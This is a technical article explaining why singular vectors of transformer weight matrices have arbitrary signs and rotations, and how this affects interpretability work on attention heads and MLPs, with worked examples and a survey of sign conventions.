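# Sign, rotation and factorization ambiguities in singular value decompositions of network weights

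## The singular value decomposition and the matrices of an attention head

The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, writes any matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, ordered by size. A neural network stores most of what it has learned in matrices of numbers called weights. Since about 2022, researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs) have applied the SVD to the weight matrices of language models and looked for meaning in the resulting vectors. The method needs no data or further training, which is a large part of its appeal. But some features of the vectors are arbitrary, so two people can correctly decompose the same network and get different vectors. Anyone interpreting a vector first needs to know which of its features are arbitrary.

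### What the decomposition does

A matrix M with m rows and n columns turns a column vector x of n numbers into a column vector Mx of m numbers. The SVD rewrites M as

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are the right singular vectors, and u₁, u₂, … are the left singular vectors. Each set is orthonormal, meaning that its vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values. In this sum they are all positive and listed from largest to smallest, and their count r is the rank of M. Writing out the full matrices U, Σ and V may add singular values of zero, which contribute nothing to the sum.

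Each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ has rank one, so its output always lies along a single line. The term takes the dot product of the input x with vᵢ, which measures how much of x lies along vᵢ, and multiplies uᵢ by that number and by σᵢ. This is why vᵢ is the term's read direction and uᵢ is its write direction. Since the read directions are at right angles to each other, only the first term gives a nonzero output for an input along v₁.

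A small case shows all of this. Let M have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The usual way to do the SVD by hand is to form MᵀM, whose eigenvectors (the vectors it only stretches) are the vᵢ and whose stretch factors are the squares of the σᵢ. Here MᵀM has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It sends (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5), so

- σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2
- σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with v₂ = (1, −1)/√2

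The write directions follow from uᵢ = Mvᵢ/σᵢ, which gives u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. The first term is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the second is the matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They add up to M. For the input x = (1, 0), the first term returns (1.5, 4.5) and the second returns (1.5, −0.5), which sum to (3, 4), the first column of M. For x = (1, 1), the second term returns the zero vector.

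The squared entries of M sum to 50, as do its squared singular values, 45 and 5. The first term therefore accounts for 90% of this sum, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to M. For this reason, people who decompose weights usually start with the largest singular values. But this ranking depends only on the matrix, and a term with a large σᵢ has very little effect if the network's inputs to the matrix seldom have a component along vᵢ.

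### The residual stream and the attention head

The matrices come from transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one. Most later work describes what happens to these vectors as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores are used to predict the next token.

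The two kinds of layer are the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, and the attention layer, which moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and pointed out that this is equivalent to each head multiplying its own result by its own block and adding the product to the stream, so one can study each head by itself.

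An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V (for query, key and value) each map the d-dimensional residual stream to a much smaller dimension d_h, the head dimension, which is often 64 or 128. W_O maps d_h dimensions back to d. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often in this literature, has d = 1024, d_h = 64, and 24 layers with 16 heads each.

Let x_t be the stream at the token that is looking for information and x_s the stream at a token it might look at. The head forms a query W_Q x_t and a key W_K x_s, and scores the pair by their dot product:

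(W_Q x_t)ᵀ(W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_s

It divides the scores by √d_h and passes them through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights A_ts that sum to one over s. Then it moves the information. It computes a value W_V x_s for each token, adds up the values with those weights, and multiplies by W_O:

output at t = W_O Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s = Σ_s A_ts (W_O W_V) x_s

The second equality holds because the A_ts are numbers, so W_O can move inside the sum. In the resulting expression, W_V appears only with W_O in front of it, and W_Q only together with W_K. Nothing else in the network uses the 64 numbers in between, so the head's behaviour depends only on two products. The OV product, W_O W_V, fixes what the head writes when it attends to a token, and the QK product, W_QᵀW_K, fixes how strongly it attends. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and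 Crovella, 2026) uses a single symbol, Ω, for the QK product, since its two factors never appear apart.

Models often add constant vectors, called biases, to queries, keys and values. One can include the biases in the weight matrices by giving the input vector x an extra coordinate that always equals 1. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) builds enlarged matrices on this principle before decomposing them. Unlike GPT-2, many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. This puts another matrix between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so no single QK product describes the head at every distance between tokens.

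In GPT-2 medium the OV product is a 1024 × 1024 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because any input is first reduced to 64 numbers. Its SVD therefore has at most 64 nonzero terms, and at least 960 of its singular values are exactly zero. The running model never forms this matrix, because multiplying by the two thin factors in turn takes far less computation. Analysts form it to study the head.

In the SVD of the OV product, term i measures how much of an attended token's stream lies along vᵢ, scales that amount by σᵢ, and adds the result along uᵢ at the destination. The QK product outputs a score instead of writing to the stream. Its term i contributes σᵢ(uᵢ·x_t)(vᵢ·x_s) to that score, so uᵢ reads from the attending token and vᵢ reads from the attended token. The contribution is positive when the two dot products have the same sign.

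### How the practice began

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the company Conjecture, started the current line of work in 2022 with an Alignment Forum post, *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*. Other researchers had already multiplied the output weights of single neurons by the unembedding matrix to see which words each neuron promotes. Millidge and Black thought most of the resulting word lists were jumbled and suspected that the neuron was the wrong unit to study, so they tried singular vectors instead.

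The method computes the SVD of a weight matrix and selects the set of singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. It then multiplies each vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 vocabulary items, and lists the items with the highest scores.

In GPT-2 medium, the lists often had an obvious theme. For one head in layer 22, the second singular vector gave words about writing, the next two gave recordings, the seventh gave social media, and others gave newspapers and journals. Another head in the same layer listed places, except for one direction that listed computer operating systems. A third had unrelated themes, including frost, rain and dogs. One head lacked such themes; some of its vectors picked out punctuation patterns and others looked uninterpretable. The top vector of a head very often just listed the most common words in the vocabulary.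 Millidge and Black estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were interpretable.

That figure comes from Millidge and Black's hand labelling of the input matrices of all 24 MLP layers. They labelled 960 directions in about six hours, nearly three a minute, and knew what they hoped to find. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They then had GPT-3 propose themes for MLP directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each proposal. This gave a similar overall share of interpretable directions, but the hand-labelled share was lower for the first and the later singular vectors, while GPT-3's stayed level across the first 30. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency and warned that GPT-3 was biased towards finding themes. As a control, they applied the same procedure to random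 Gaussian matrices and found no themes, so the token lists do reflect something learned in training. The control does not test whether the singular vectors are better than other directions in the same trained 64-dimensional space.

They also edited matrices by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, which deletes one term and leaves the rest unchanged. When they deleted the "fire" term of a layer-22 head, the model became much less likely to complete a suitable prompt with "fire", and deleting the "ice" term made "fire" more likely. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, since other layers seemed to do similar work. The recipe also had little success on QK products. They guessed that this was because attention scores often depend on syntax, which a list of words would not show.

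More broadly, they claimed that training aligns the principal directions of weight matrices with meaningful directions in the residual stream. Much work has since pursued this idea. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used singular vectors to follow signals between heads of GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues switched single directions on and off inside heads and MLPs, and Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, split MLP matrices into pairs of a detector and an effector. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the output vocabulary matrix of models as large as GPT-OSS-120B.

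### Columns, rows and which vector is which

In this report, inputs are column vectors with the matrix on their left. Much of the literature instead writes x as a row vector with the matrix on the right, which transposes every weight matrix. Transposing M = UΣVᵀ gives Mᵀ = VΣUᵀ, so the left and right singular vectors swap.

| | Column vectors | Row vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a matrix | Mx | xM |
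| OV product | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| An OV term reads along | right singular vector | left singular vector |
| An OV term writes along | left singular vector | right singular vector |
| QK product | W_QᵀW_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
| Query side of a QK term | left singular vector | left singular vector |

The two formulas in the QK rows give the same matrix when their transposed factors are multiplied out, so only the OV product and the MLP matrices change.

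Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, while Ahmad and colleagues use row vectors. Molina (2023) also uses row vectors in *Traveling Words*, and describes a head's left singular vectors as keys that the input is compared with and its right singular vectors as the values returned. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, the head likewise reads along left singular vectors and writes along right ones. The same is true in code written with the popular library TransformerLens, whose weights "multiply on the right", according to *transformer_lens.components.attention*.

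The singular vectors for what a head reads are easy to confuse with those for what it writes, and the output does not reveal the mistake. Millidge and Black used whichever singular vectors have the same number of entries as the residual stream. This rule identifies the right set for an MLP matrix, but both sets have d entries for an OV product, so it cannot distinguish reading from writing. Interpreting a word list therefore requires knowing the order in which the matrices were multiplied. For example, *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) gives the formula W_O W_V = USV and takes its word lists from V. The order of the product suggests column vectors, in which case V lists words the head responds to. If the code multiplied in the other order, V lists words the head promotes.

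### Three kinds of freedom

TransformerLens now includes the Millidge and Black recipe as *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*. Its documentation lists two problems: numerical instability makes results differ between devices, and the library's default settings do not reproduce the original post very well. Even with exact arithmetic, the SVD would not determine every vector uniquely, and there are three separate freedoms to distinguish.

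- **Sign.** Replacing uᵢ and vᵢ by −uᵢ and −vᵢ leaves the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ exactly as it was.
- **Rotation.** When several singular values are equal, one can rotate their read directions among themselves, give their write directions the same rotation, and still have a correct SVD; when the values are merely close, a tiny change in the matrix can produce a large rotation of this kind.
- **Factorization.** For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix S, the pair (W_O S⁻¹, S W_V) has the same product as (W_O, W_V), so the head computes the same thing with different weights.

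Sign and rotation ambiguities arise because a fixed matrix can have more than one valid singular value decomposition. Factorization ambiguity is in the weights themselves, since many different pairs of W_V and W_O compute the same function. The singular vectors of W_V alone therefore depend on which of these equivalent pairs training reached. Decomposing the OV product removes that dependence, but the sign and rotation ambiguities remain.

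## Why a singular vector has no sign of its own

The sign ambiguity comes from the fact that two minus signs cancel. For any pair of singular vectors,

(−uᵢ)(−vᵢ)ᵀ = uᵢvᵢᵀ

so the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is the same matrix whichever sign the pair carries. The flipped vectors still have length one and are still perpendicular to all the others, so they meet every condition of an SVD. Flipping only one vector of the pair does not work. It turns the term into −σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and σᵢ cannot absorb the minus sign because singular values are never negative. Take the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) again. If v₁ changes sign and u₁ does not, the terms add up to the matrix with rows (0, −3) and (−5, −4).

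If the positive singular values are all different, the only freedom is to flip the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together. Each right singular vector satisfies MᵀMvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ. When no other singular value equals σᵢ, the solutions form a line through the origin, which contains exactly two unit vectors, vᵢ and −vᵢ. Choosing one also determines the write direction, since uᵢ = Mvᵢ/σᵢ. Each term therefore has two versions, and a matrix of rank r has 2ʳ equally valid decompositions. The small example has four, and an OV product of rank 64 has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion.

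### Where the returned sign comes from

A program has to return one of these decompositions. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe the sign it returns as essentially random, a by-product of steps taken for numerical stability. They decomposed one small matrix with two standard MATLAB routines, svd and svds, which use different algorithms and returned opposite signs for the first three pairs of singular vectors. Because svds also has a random component, running it twice on the same matrix can give different signs.

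Most interpretability code runs on the Python library PyTorch, where moving a matrix to different hardware can also change the signs of its singular vectors. PyTorch uses a divide-and-conquer routine on a CPU and, by default, a Jacobi routine on a GPU. The documentation for *torch.linalg.svd* warns that different hardware and software may return different singular vectors. Rounding can also change a sign, because such algorithms often choose between adding and subtracting based on the sign of an intermediate number. If that number is very close to zero, an error in its last digit can change the choice. *SVD-ViT* (Murata and Hotta, 2026) names rounding errors in parallel computation as one cause of inconsistent signs.

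An SVD routine can also return the same sign on every run without that sign reflecting anything about the matrix. Bro and colleagues decomposed a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every number in the table is positive, yet every entry of the first right singular vector came out negative. They report that MATLAB's routine at the time did this for any all-positive matrix.

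Small changes to the matrix can also flip the sign. In another test, Bro and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 of 265 face photographs at random and decomposed each sample. The second component, displayed as an image, was sometimes the photographic negative of the one from an earlier sample. The same problem arises when comparing two checkpoints of a network, or a model before and after fine-tuning.

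### What every valid choice has in common

All 2ʳ decompositions contain the same rank-one terms, so the choice of signs doesn't affect anything that depends only on a whole term. For example, deleting a term has the same effect on the model whichever sign the software returned.

The sign ambiguity also leaves the pairing of read and write directions unchanged. If an input along vᵢ produces an output along uᵢ, then an input along −vᵢ produces an output along −uᵢ. No valid decomposition pairs vᵢ with −uᵢ, so anyone who reverses one vector, for example to make a plot tidier, has to reverse the other too.

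In an OV product, the singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ both lie in the residual stream, so one can take their dot product. Flipping both signs leaves it unchanged, because (−uᵢ)·(−vᵢ) = uᵢ·vᵢ. If the head attends to a token whose residual stream is exactly vᵢ, the i-th term outputs σᵢuᵢ, whose component along vᵢ is σᵢ(uᵢ·vᵢ). The term therefore adds more of vᵢ at the destination when the dot product is positive and subtracts some of vᵢ when it is negative.

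In the small example, both dot products are 4/√20, about 0.89, so both terms reinforce. Multiplying each dot product by its singular value gives 6 and 2. Their sum is 8, which equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, 3 and 5, and can be computed without an SVD.

The size of uᵢ·vᵢ matters as much as its sign. Two unrelated random directions in a stream of 1024 dimensions typically have a dot product of around ±0.03. A term with uᵢ·vᵢ = −0.02 therefore writes to a direction unrelated to the one it reads, and calling it a reversing term would be a mistake. The sign also describes only one term, whereas eigenvalue tests for copying apply to the whole head. An MLP matrix has no comparable dot product, because one vector of each pair has an entry per neuron and the other has an entry per stream dimension.

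### How top and bottom tokens swap places

Sign matters most in practice when a researcher names a direction after the vocabulary items with the highest scores. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and an OV term has σ = 3 and write direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The table lists the unembedding vectors of five words and their dot products with u and −u.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score with u | Score with −u |
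|---|---|---|---|
| summer | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| warm | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| the | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| cold | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| winter | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 1.4 |

Two runs of the software on the same head can give opposite directions, one with "summer" and "warm" at the top and the other with "winter" and "cold". If the singular value is 3 and the token "July" has v·x = 0.5, the term writes 3 × 0.5 × u = 1.5u and raises the score of "summer" by 2.1. Flipping the signs of both u and v changes the dot product to −0.5 and the write direction to −u, so the output is still 1.5u. A token with v·x = −0.5 under the original v raises the score of "winter" by 2.1 with either choice of sign.

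Calling this a summer direction describes only half of what the term does. A fuller description would list both ends of u and both ends of v, and say which end of u pairs with which end of v. The two ends of a real direction need not be opposites like these, and one may have a clear theme while the other has no apparent theme.

The arbitrary sign affects comparisons between models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* labels each direction of the output vocabulary matrix by its 20 highest-scoring tokens. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists changed from punctuation and brackets to words in Turkish, Korean and English, which the paper attributes to post-training. But a sign flip between the two runs would also produce a completely different list, and the paper's five lines of code do not fix a sign. A flip would also change the paper's coherence score,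 which is computed from the same top tokens and fell from 0.33 to 0.23 for one of these directions. Printing the 20 lowest-scoring tokens for the same directions in the base model would be an easy check. If the multilingual words already appear among them, post-training did not introduce them.

### Cases where the sign seems to be real

Unlike a singular vector, an MLP neuron with a ReLU or GELU activation has a sign. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weights b adds max(0, w·x)b to the residual stream. Reversing the signs of both sets of weights gives max(0, −w·x)(−b), which is a different function. For example, when w·x = 2, the original neuron adds 2b and the reversed one adds nothing. Reversing the weights also changes the function of a neuron with GELU, the smoothed version of ReLU that GPT-2 uses.

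The singular vectors of the MLP's input matrix have no sign of their own either. The vector uᵢ has one entry per neuron, and term i of the decomposition adds σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j. Flipping the signs of both vectors reverses both vᵢ·x and uᵢⱼ, so each neuron receives the same input as before. Moving the stream along vᵢ pushes neurons with positive entries in uᵢ towards switching on, while moving it the other way pushes those with negative entries. Because of the activation function, the effects of the two ends of the direction are not simply mirror images, which is another reason to describe both.

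In a QK product, the sign of one projection means little without the sign of the other, because only the product of the two projections enters the attention score. With σᵢ = 5 and projections of −2 and −1, the contribution is +10 before division by √d_h. A single term therefore raises the score when both projections are positive or both are negative, and lowers it when their signs differ.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, give an example from Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, automatic labelling described the query side of the second QK term as words for religious and cultural festivals, and the key side as months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when they set the term's singular value to zero. That result does not depend on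 the signs of the singular vectors, but the labels do, because they describe only the positive end of each vector. A query token and a key token that both project negatively also raise the attention score through this term.

A network may in practice use only one side of a singular direction. In GPT-2 small's head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), Ahmad and colleagues found that the top singular direction gives the first token of a text a value 20 to 25 times larger than later tokens, whose values are negligible or negative. The algebra still allows both signs, but the inputs determine which end is in use. It is reasonable to make that end positive and name the direction after it, as long as the label comes with a note that it describes the data as well as the weights.

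In the seventh direction of the same head, by contrast, people's names had an average value of +3.52 and words for actions, such as "went" and "gave", averaged −4.44. Ahmad and colleagues say that action tokens are "suppressed", but that wording depends on the sign. A value of −4.44 makes the term larger in magnitude than +3.52 does, with the opposite sign. After a flip, the same wording would describe a direction that detects actions and suppresses names. The two averages would still be almost 8 units apart.

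The same care applies to interventions. Ahmad and colleagues changed the model's choice between "he" and "she" by altering a single number along a direction. This effect is a property of the model, but adding +5 on one machine may correspond to adding −5 on another. To make such an experiment repeatable, researchers have to publish the vector itself or the rule that fixed its sign.

### Conventions and what they assume

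The simplest convention makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive. By default, *randomized_svd* in the Python data analysis library scikit-learn finds this entry in each left singular vector and, if it is negative, flips the signs of both that vector and its matching right singular vector. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer borrowed this code for the library TensorLy, with an option to use the right singular vector instead. The two choices can give different signs. For the matrix with −1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the left-hand rule gives u = (1, 0) and v = (−1, 0), while the right-hand rule gives u = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 0).

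This convention gives repeatable results as long as one entry is clearly the largest in magnitude. In the small example, the entries of v₂ are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the right-hand rule leaves the sign to rounding error. Two checkpoints of a network can fall on opposite sides of such a tie. The rule can also change with the software. In version 1.5, scikit-learn switched several of its decomposition tools from choosing the sign by the transformed data to choosing it by the component's own entries, so that different solvers would agree. Even where the rule is stable, the sign it chooses is meaningful only if the coordinates are. The largest of 1024 stream coordinates usually has no meaning to a reader. In a vocabulary matrix, each entry of the left vector belongs to a token, so the same rule puts the most strongly affected token at the top of the ranking.

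Bro and colleagues wanted a sign that reflects the data. Their rule points each singular vector the same way as most of the vectors it represents. For the left singular vector uₖ, they compute

s_left = Σⱼ sign(uₖ·yⱼ)(uₖ·yⱼ)²

where yⱼ is column j of the matrix after subtracting all the other terms. A positive sum means that uₖ already points the right way. A matching sum, s_right, uses vₖ and the rows. If the two sums call for different signs, the one with the larger absolute value decides for the pair.

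For an SVD the formula simplifies. Since uₖ·yⱼ equals σₖ times entry j of vₖ, written vₖⱼ,

s_left = σₖ² Σⱼ sign(vₖⱼ)vₖⱼ²

So the rule compares the squared length in vₖ's positive entries with that in its negative entries, does the same for uₖ, and takes the sign from the more lopsided vector. In the second term of the small example, v₂ is evenly split, so s_left = 0. For u₂ = (3, −1)/√10 the split is 0.9 to 0.1, so s_right = 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the rule leaves the pair's sign unchanged.

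This rule works well for the data Bro and colleagues had in mind. When they applied it to 100 random resamples of a set of 61 light spectra, the leading singular vectors kept a consistent sign across all the resamples. Each spectrum is a measurement, so "the direction most spectra point in" has a clear meaning.

A column of an OV product is what the head writes for an input of +1 along one stream coordinate, but −1 would be an equally natural input. In many current models, reversing the sign of a coordinate in every matrix that reads or writes it would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but the rule might then give the other sign. The rule's sums are also likely to be small. If the entries of a 1024-dimensional singular vector were random, s_left/σₖ² would typically be about 0.05 in size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bro and colleagues say that the sign becomes arbitrary when the dot products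 are close to zero.

The rule makes more sense for matrices whose rows or columns correspond to things with their own sign, such as the vocabulary matrix, where each row corresponds to a token. Each column of an MLP's output matrix is the direction one neuron adds to the output when it is active, and a ReLU neuron can never add the negative of that direction.

To choose signs in GPT-2 small, Molina compared each write direction and its negative with all the token embeddings and kept the sign that gave the largest dot product with any of them. In the last layer this produced readable pairs, such as "Dairy" leading to "USDA" and "engine" leading to "drivers" in a head related to jobs and industries. The method depends on the write direction promoting tokens, which is doubtful early in the network. Molina found no interpretable heads in layer 0 and only one in layer 5.

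The dot product also grows with the length of a token's embedding vector, which biases the choice of sign towards tokens with long embeddings. In Molina's own measurements of GPT-2, unusual tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" have the longest embeddings, and common words such as "at" and "in" have the shortest. One unusual token can therefore decide the sign of a direction even when the tokens at the other end have a clearer theme.

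One could instead run text through the model and choose the sign that makes the average activation positive. This ties the sign to what the network processes, but the result depends on the text used. For the seventh direction of head 9.6, a sample consisting only of names and action words has a positive average if names make up more than about 56% of it, and a negative one otherwise. Even for the one-sided direction, the sign could depend on the length of the text. If later tokens had negative values one twenty-fifth the size of the first token's, the average would turn negative in any text longer than 26 tokens. Squaring the activations while keeping their signs, as Bro and colleagues do with their dot products, would give the large value more weight and raise that limit to 626 tokens.

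Another option is to keep both signs, as Cho and colleagues do by treating vᵢ and −vᵢ as separate candidate features. Their labelling tool passes each projection through a ReLU, so a single vector would reveal only its positive side. They took both signs of three singular vectors of each type (query, key, value and output) from each of the 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, giving 12,288 candidates. In head 11 of layer 2, the labels they report (years and numbers for queries, the strings "pre" and "post" for keys) belong to the negative ends of the top vectors. Labelling only the vectors as returned would have missed these. Keeping both ends also gives twice as many chances for a spurious label, and Cho and colleagues note that such tools can produce plausible explanations for random directions.

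To measure how strongly a head responds to a word, they use absolute projections. With h as the word's vector in the stream and ωᵢ as the singular values of the OV product, the score for the top three read directions is ω₁|v₁·h| + ω₂|v₂·h| + ω₃|v₃·h|. Flipping the sign of a singular vector doesn't change this score. But a word with projection +3 and a word with projection −3 also get the same score, although the head writes opposite vectors for them, so the score can't be used to describe the content of the response.

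To compare two heads without losing this information, Cho and colleagues subtract their top QK terms as whole matrices and measure the size of the difference. With singular values λ and λ′ and vector pairs (q, k) and (q′, k′), the squared distance is

λ² + λ′² − 2λλ′(q·q′)(k·k′)

Flipping either head's pair changes the sign of both dot products, so their product stays the same. In the plot of all the heads, however, each head is represented by q, k, −q and −k together. If these are stacked into one long vector, a flip negates the whole vector, so a head's position in the plot can still depend on the sign the software returned.

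### When later layers receive the vectors

These conventions concern what a human reads. The sign affects the computation when a network contains an SVD and passes on one vector of each pair. Murata and Hotta built such a network for classifying images. It cuts an image into patches, each with its own vector, and at a chosen layer it computes an SVD of the matrix X of these vectors, which are activations rather than weights. It then forms new tokens UᵀX from the leading left singular vectors and passes them to the following layers.

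Since UᵀX = ΣVᵀ, each new token is σᵢvᵢᵀ. It does not include uᵢ, which would have cancelled a change of sign, so two similar images can produce tokens that point in opposite directions. In Murata and Hotta's visualizations, the main object of an image appeared as positive for some inputs and negative for others. They warn that this may make the representation inconsistent and training unstable, and recommend adding a mechanism that keeps signs consistent across inputs. PyTorch has a stricter rule, that a training loss must not depend on the sign at all, but it checks for violations only when the matrix contains complex numbers.

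Murata and Hotta did not test how much harm the flips do. Their network still beat the standard one on all five datasets. On a bird dataset, accuracy rose from 84.50% to 86.74% when they inserted the module after layer 11 of 12, so the remaining layer and the retraining of the whole model evidently compensated for the flips. When they inserted the module after layer 12, accuracy fell to 42.18%, which they attributed to a mismatch between the new tokens and the final classifier. Random signs may have contributed, because reversing a token reverses the scores of a classifier that only takes weighted sums, and there is no later layer to correct for this.

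## Why equal or nearly equal singular values leave the vectors free to rotate

Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged, but when singular values are equal, the terms can change while their sum stays the same. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, −3) has two singular values of 3. One correct SVD has v₁ = (1, 0) with u₁ = (1, 0), and v₂ = (0, 1) with u₂ = (0, −1). Another has v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 with u₁ = (1, −1)/√2, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 with u₂ = (1, 1)/√2.

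If this matrix were a head's OV product, the two decompositions would suggest different interpretations of the head. In the first, the dot products uᵢ·vᵢ are 1 and −1, so one term reinforces its input direction and the other reverses it. In the second, both dot products are zero, so neither term appears to copy or reverse its input. Only the sum of the dot products, which is zero in both cases, is a property of the matrix itself.

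### The exact case

Suppose k singular values share the same positive value σ. Put their read directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V_k, and their write directions as the columns of U_k. The k terms then add up to σU_kV_kᵀ. Now take any orthogonal k × k matrix R, meaning one with RRᵀ = I. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Replacing U_k by U_kR and V_k by V_kR gives

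σ(U_kR)(V_kR)ᵀ = σU_kRRᵀV_kᵀ = σU_kV_kᵀ

The new columns are still orthonormal, so this is another valid SVD.

No other choice of singular vectors is possible for these k equal values. The read directions for σ are solutions of MᵀMv = σ²v, which form a k-dimensional space, and every orthonormal basis of that space has the form V_kR for some orthogonal matrix R. Since u = Mv/σ, the write directions are then U_kR, with the same R. Sign flips are the case k = 1, where R can only be 1 or −1. Two equal values leave one angle free, and k equal values leave k(k−1)/2 angles free, or 45 when k = 10.

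Unequal singular values prevent this rotation. If Σ_k holds the k singular values on its diagonal, the rotated terms add up to U_kRΣ_kRᵀV_kᵀ, which equals the original sum only if RΣ_k = Σ_kR. Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives Rᵢⱼσⱼ = σᵢRᵢⱼ. If σᵢ and σⱼ differ, Rᵢⱼ must be zero, so R can't mix the i-th and j-th singular vectors.

This freedom to rotate can mislead someone interpreting the vectors. Suppose two terms of an OV product both have σ = 3, and their write directions u₁ and u₂ promote city names and musical instruments, respectively. Rotating the pair by 45° gives (u₁ + u₂)/√2, whose token list mixes cities with instruments, and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, whose list has cities at the top and instruments at the bottom. A reader of the second list might conclude that the head treats cities and instruments as opposites.

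Deleting a single term also has a different effect after the turn. Suppose a token has v₁·x = 1 and v₂·x = 0, so the intact head writes 3u₁, which is purely "city". Deleting the turned term that writes along (u₁ + u₂)/√2 leaves 1.5u₁ − 1.5u₂. The edited head now suppresses instruments, which the intact head did not do for this token. Deleting both terms has the same effect in every valid decomposition.

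PyTorch's documentation describes this freedom for *torch.svd*, a function PyTorch plans to remove. The page for its replacement, *torch.linalg.svd*, mentions only signs as the reason the decomposition isn't unique, so a user who reads only that page could miss the rotation.

### Zero singular values

When σ = 0, the formula u = Mv/σ no longer applies, so v no longer determines u. The term 0·uvᵀ is the zero matrix for any u and v, so the leftover read directions and the leftover write directions can rotate by independent orthogonal matrices.

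An OV product in GPT-2 medium has at least 960 zero singular values. The corresponding read directions span the inputs that the product maps to zero, and the write directions span the part of the residual stream that the head never writes to. Both spaces are properties of the head, but the individual vectors that a program returns for each space, and the way it pairs them, are arbitrary.

The full SVD of a rectangular matrix also includes unpaired singular vectors. GPT-2 medium's MLP input matrix has 4096 rows and 1024 columns, so 3072 of its left singular vectors have no matching right singular vector. The *torch.svd* page describes such vectors as arbitrary bases. In an OV product, rounding turns singular values that should be exactly zero into tiny positive numbers. The program sorts these like any other singular values and returns 1024 ordered pairs, of which the last 960 reflect rounding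 errors. An analyst has to discard them using the known rank of 64.

### Nearly equal values in a 2 × 2 matrix

The nonzero singular values of a trained matrix are hardly ever exactly equal, so each of their singular vectors is unique up to sign. But if two singular values are close, a small change to the matrix may rotate their vectors through a large angle. The matrix with rows (1 + δ, η) and (η, 1 − δ), where δ and η are small, has two nearly equal singular values. If η = 0, they are 1 + δ and 1 − δ, and the vectors lie along the coordinate axes.

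Subtracting the identity matrix leaves a remainder with rows (δ, η) and (η, −δ). With ρ = √(δ² + η²) and an angle θ defined by tan 2θ = η/δ, the remainder equals ρ times the matrix with rows (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and (sin 2θ, −cos 2θ). This matrix is a reflection that leaves (cos θ, sin θ) in place and reverses the perpendicular vector. Adding the identity back gives singular values 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and the top singular vector is (cos θ, sin θ). So η has turned both singular vectors by θ.

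| δ | η | Singular values | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.0010 and 0.9990 | 2.9° |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0014 and 0.9986 | 22.5° |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0100 and 0.9900 | 42.1° |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.3002 and 0.6998 | 0.95° |

In the third row, a change equal to 1% of the diagonal entries rotates the two vectors by nearly 45°, the angle at which they would be blended equally. The same change has little effect in the last row because the singular values there differ by 0.6 instead of 0.002.

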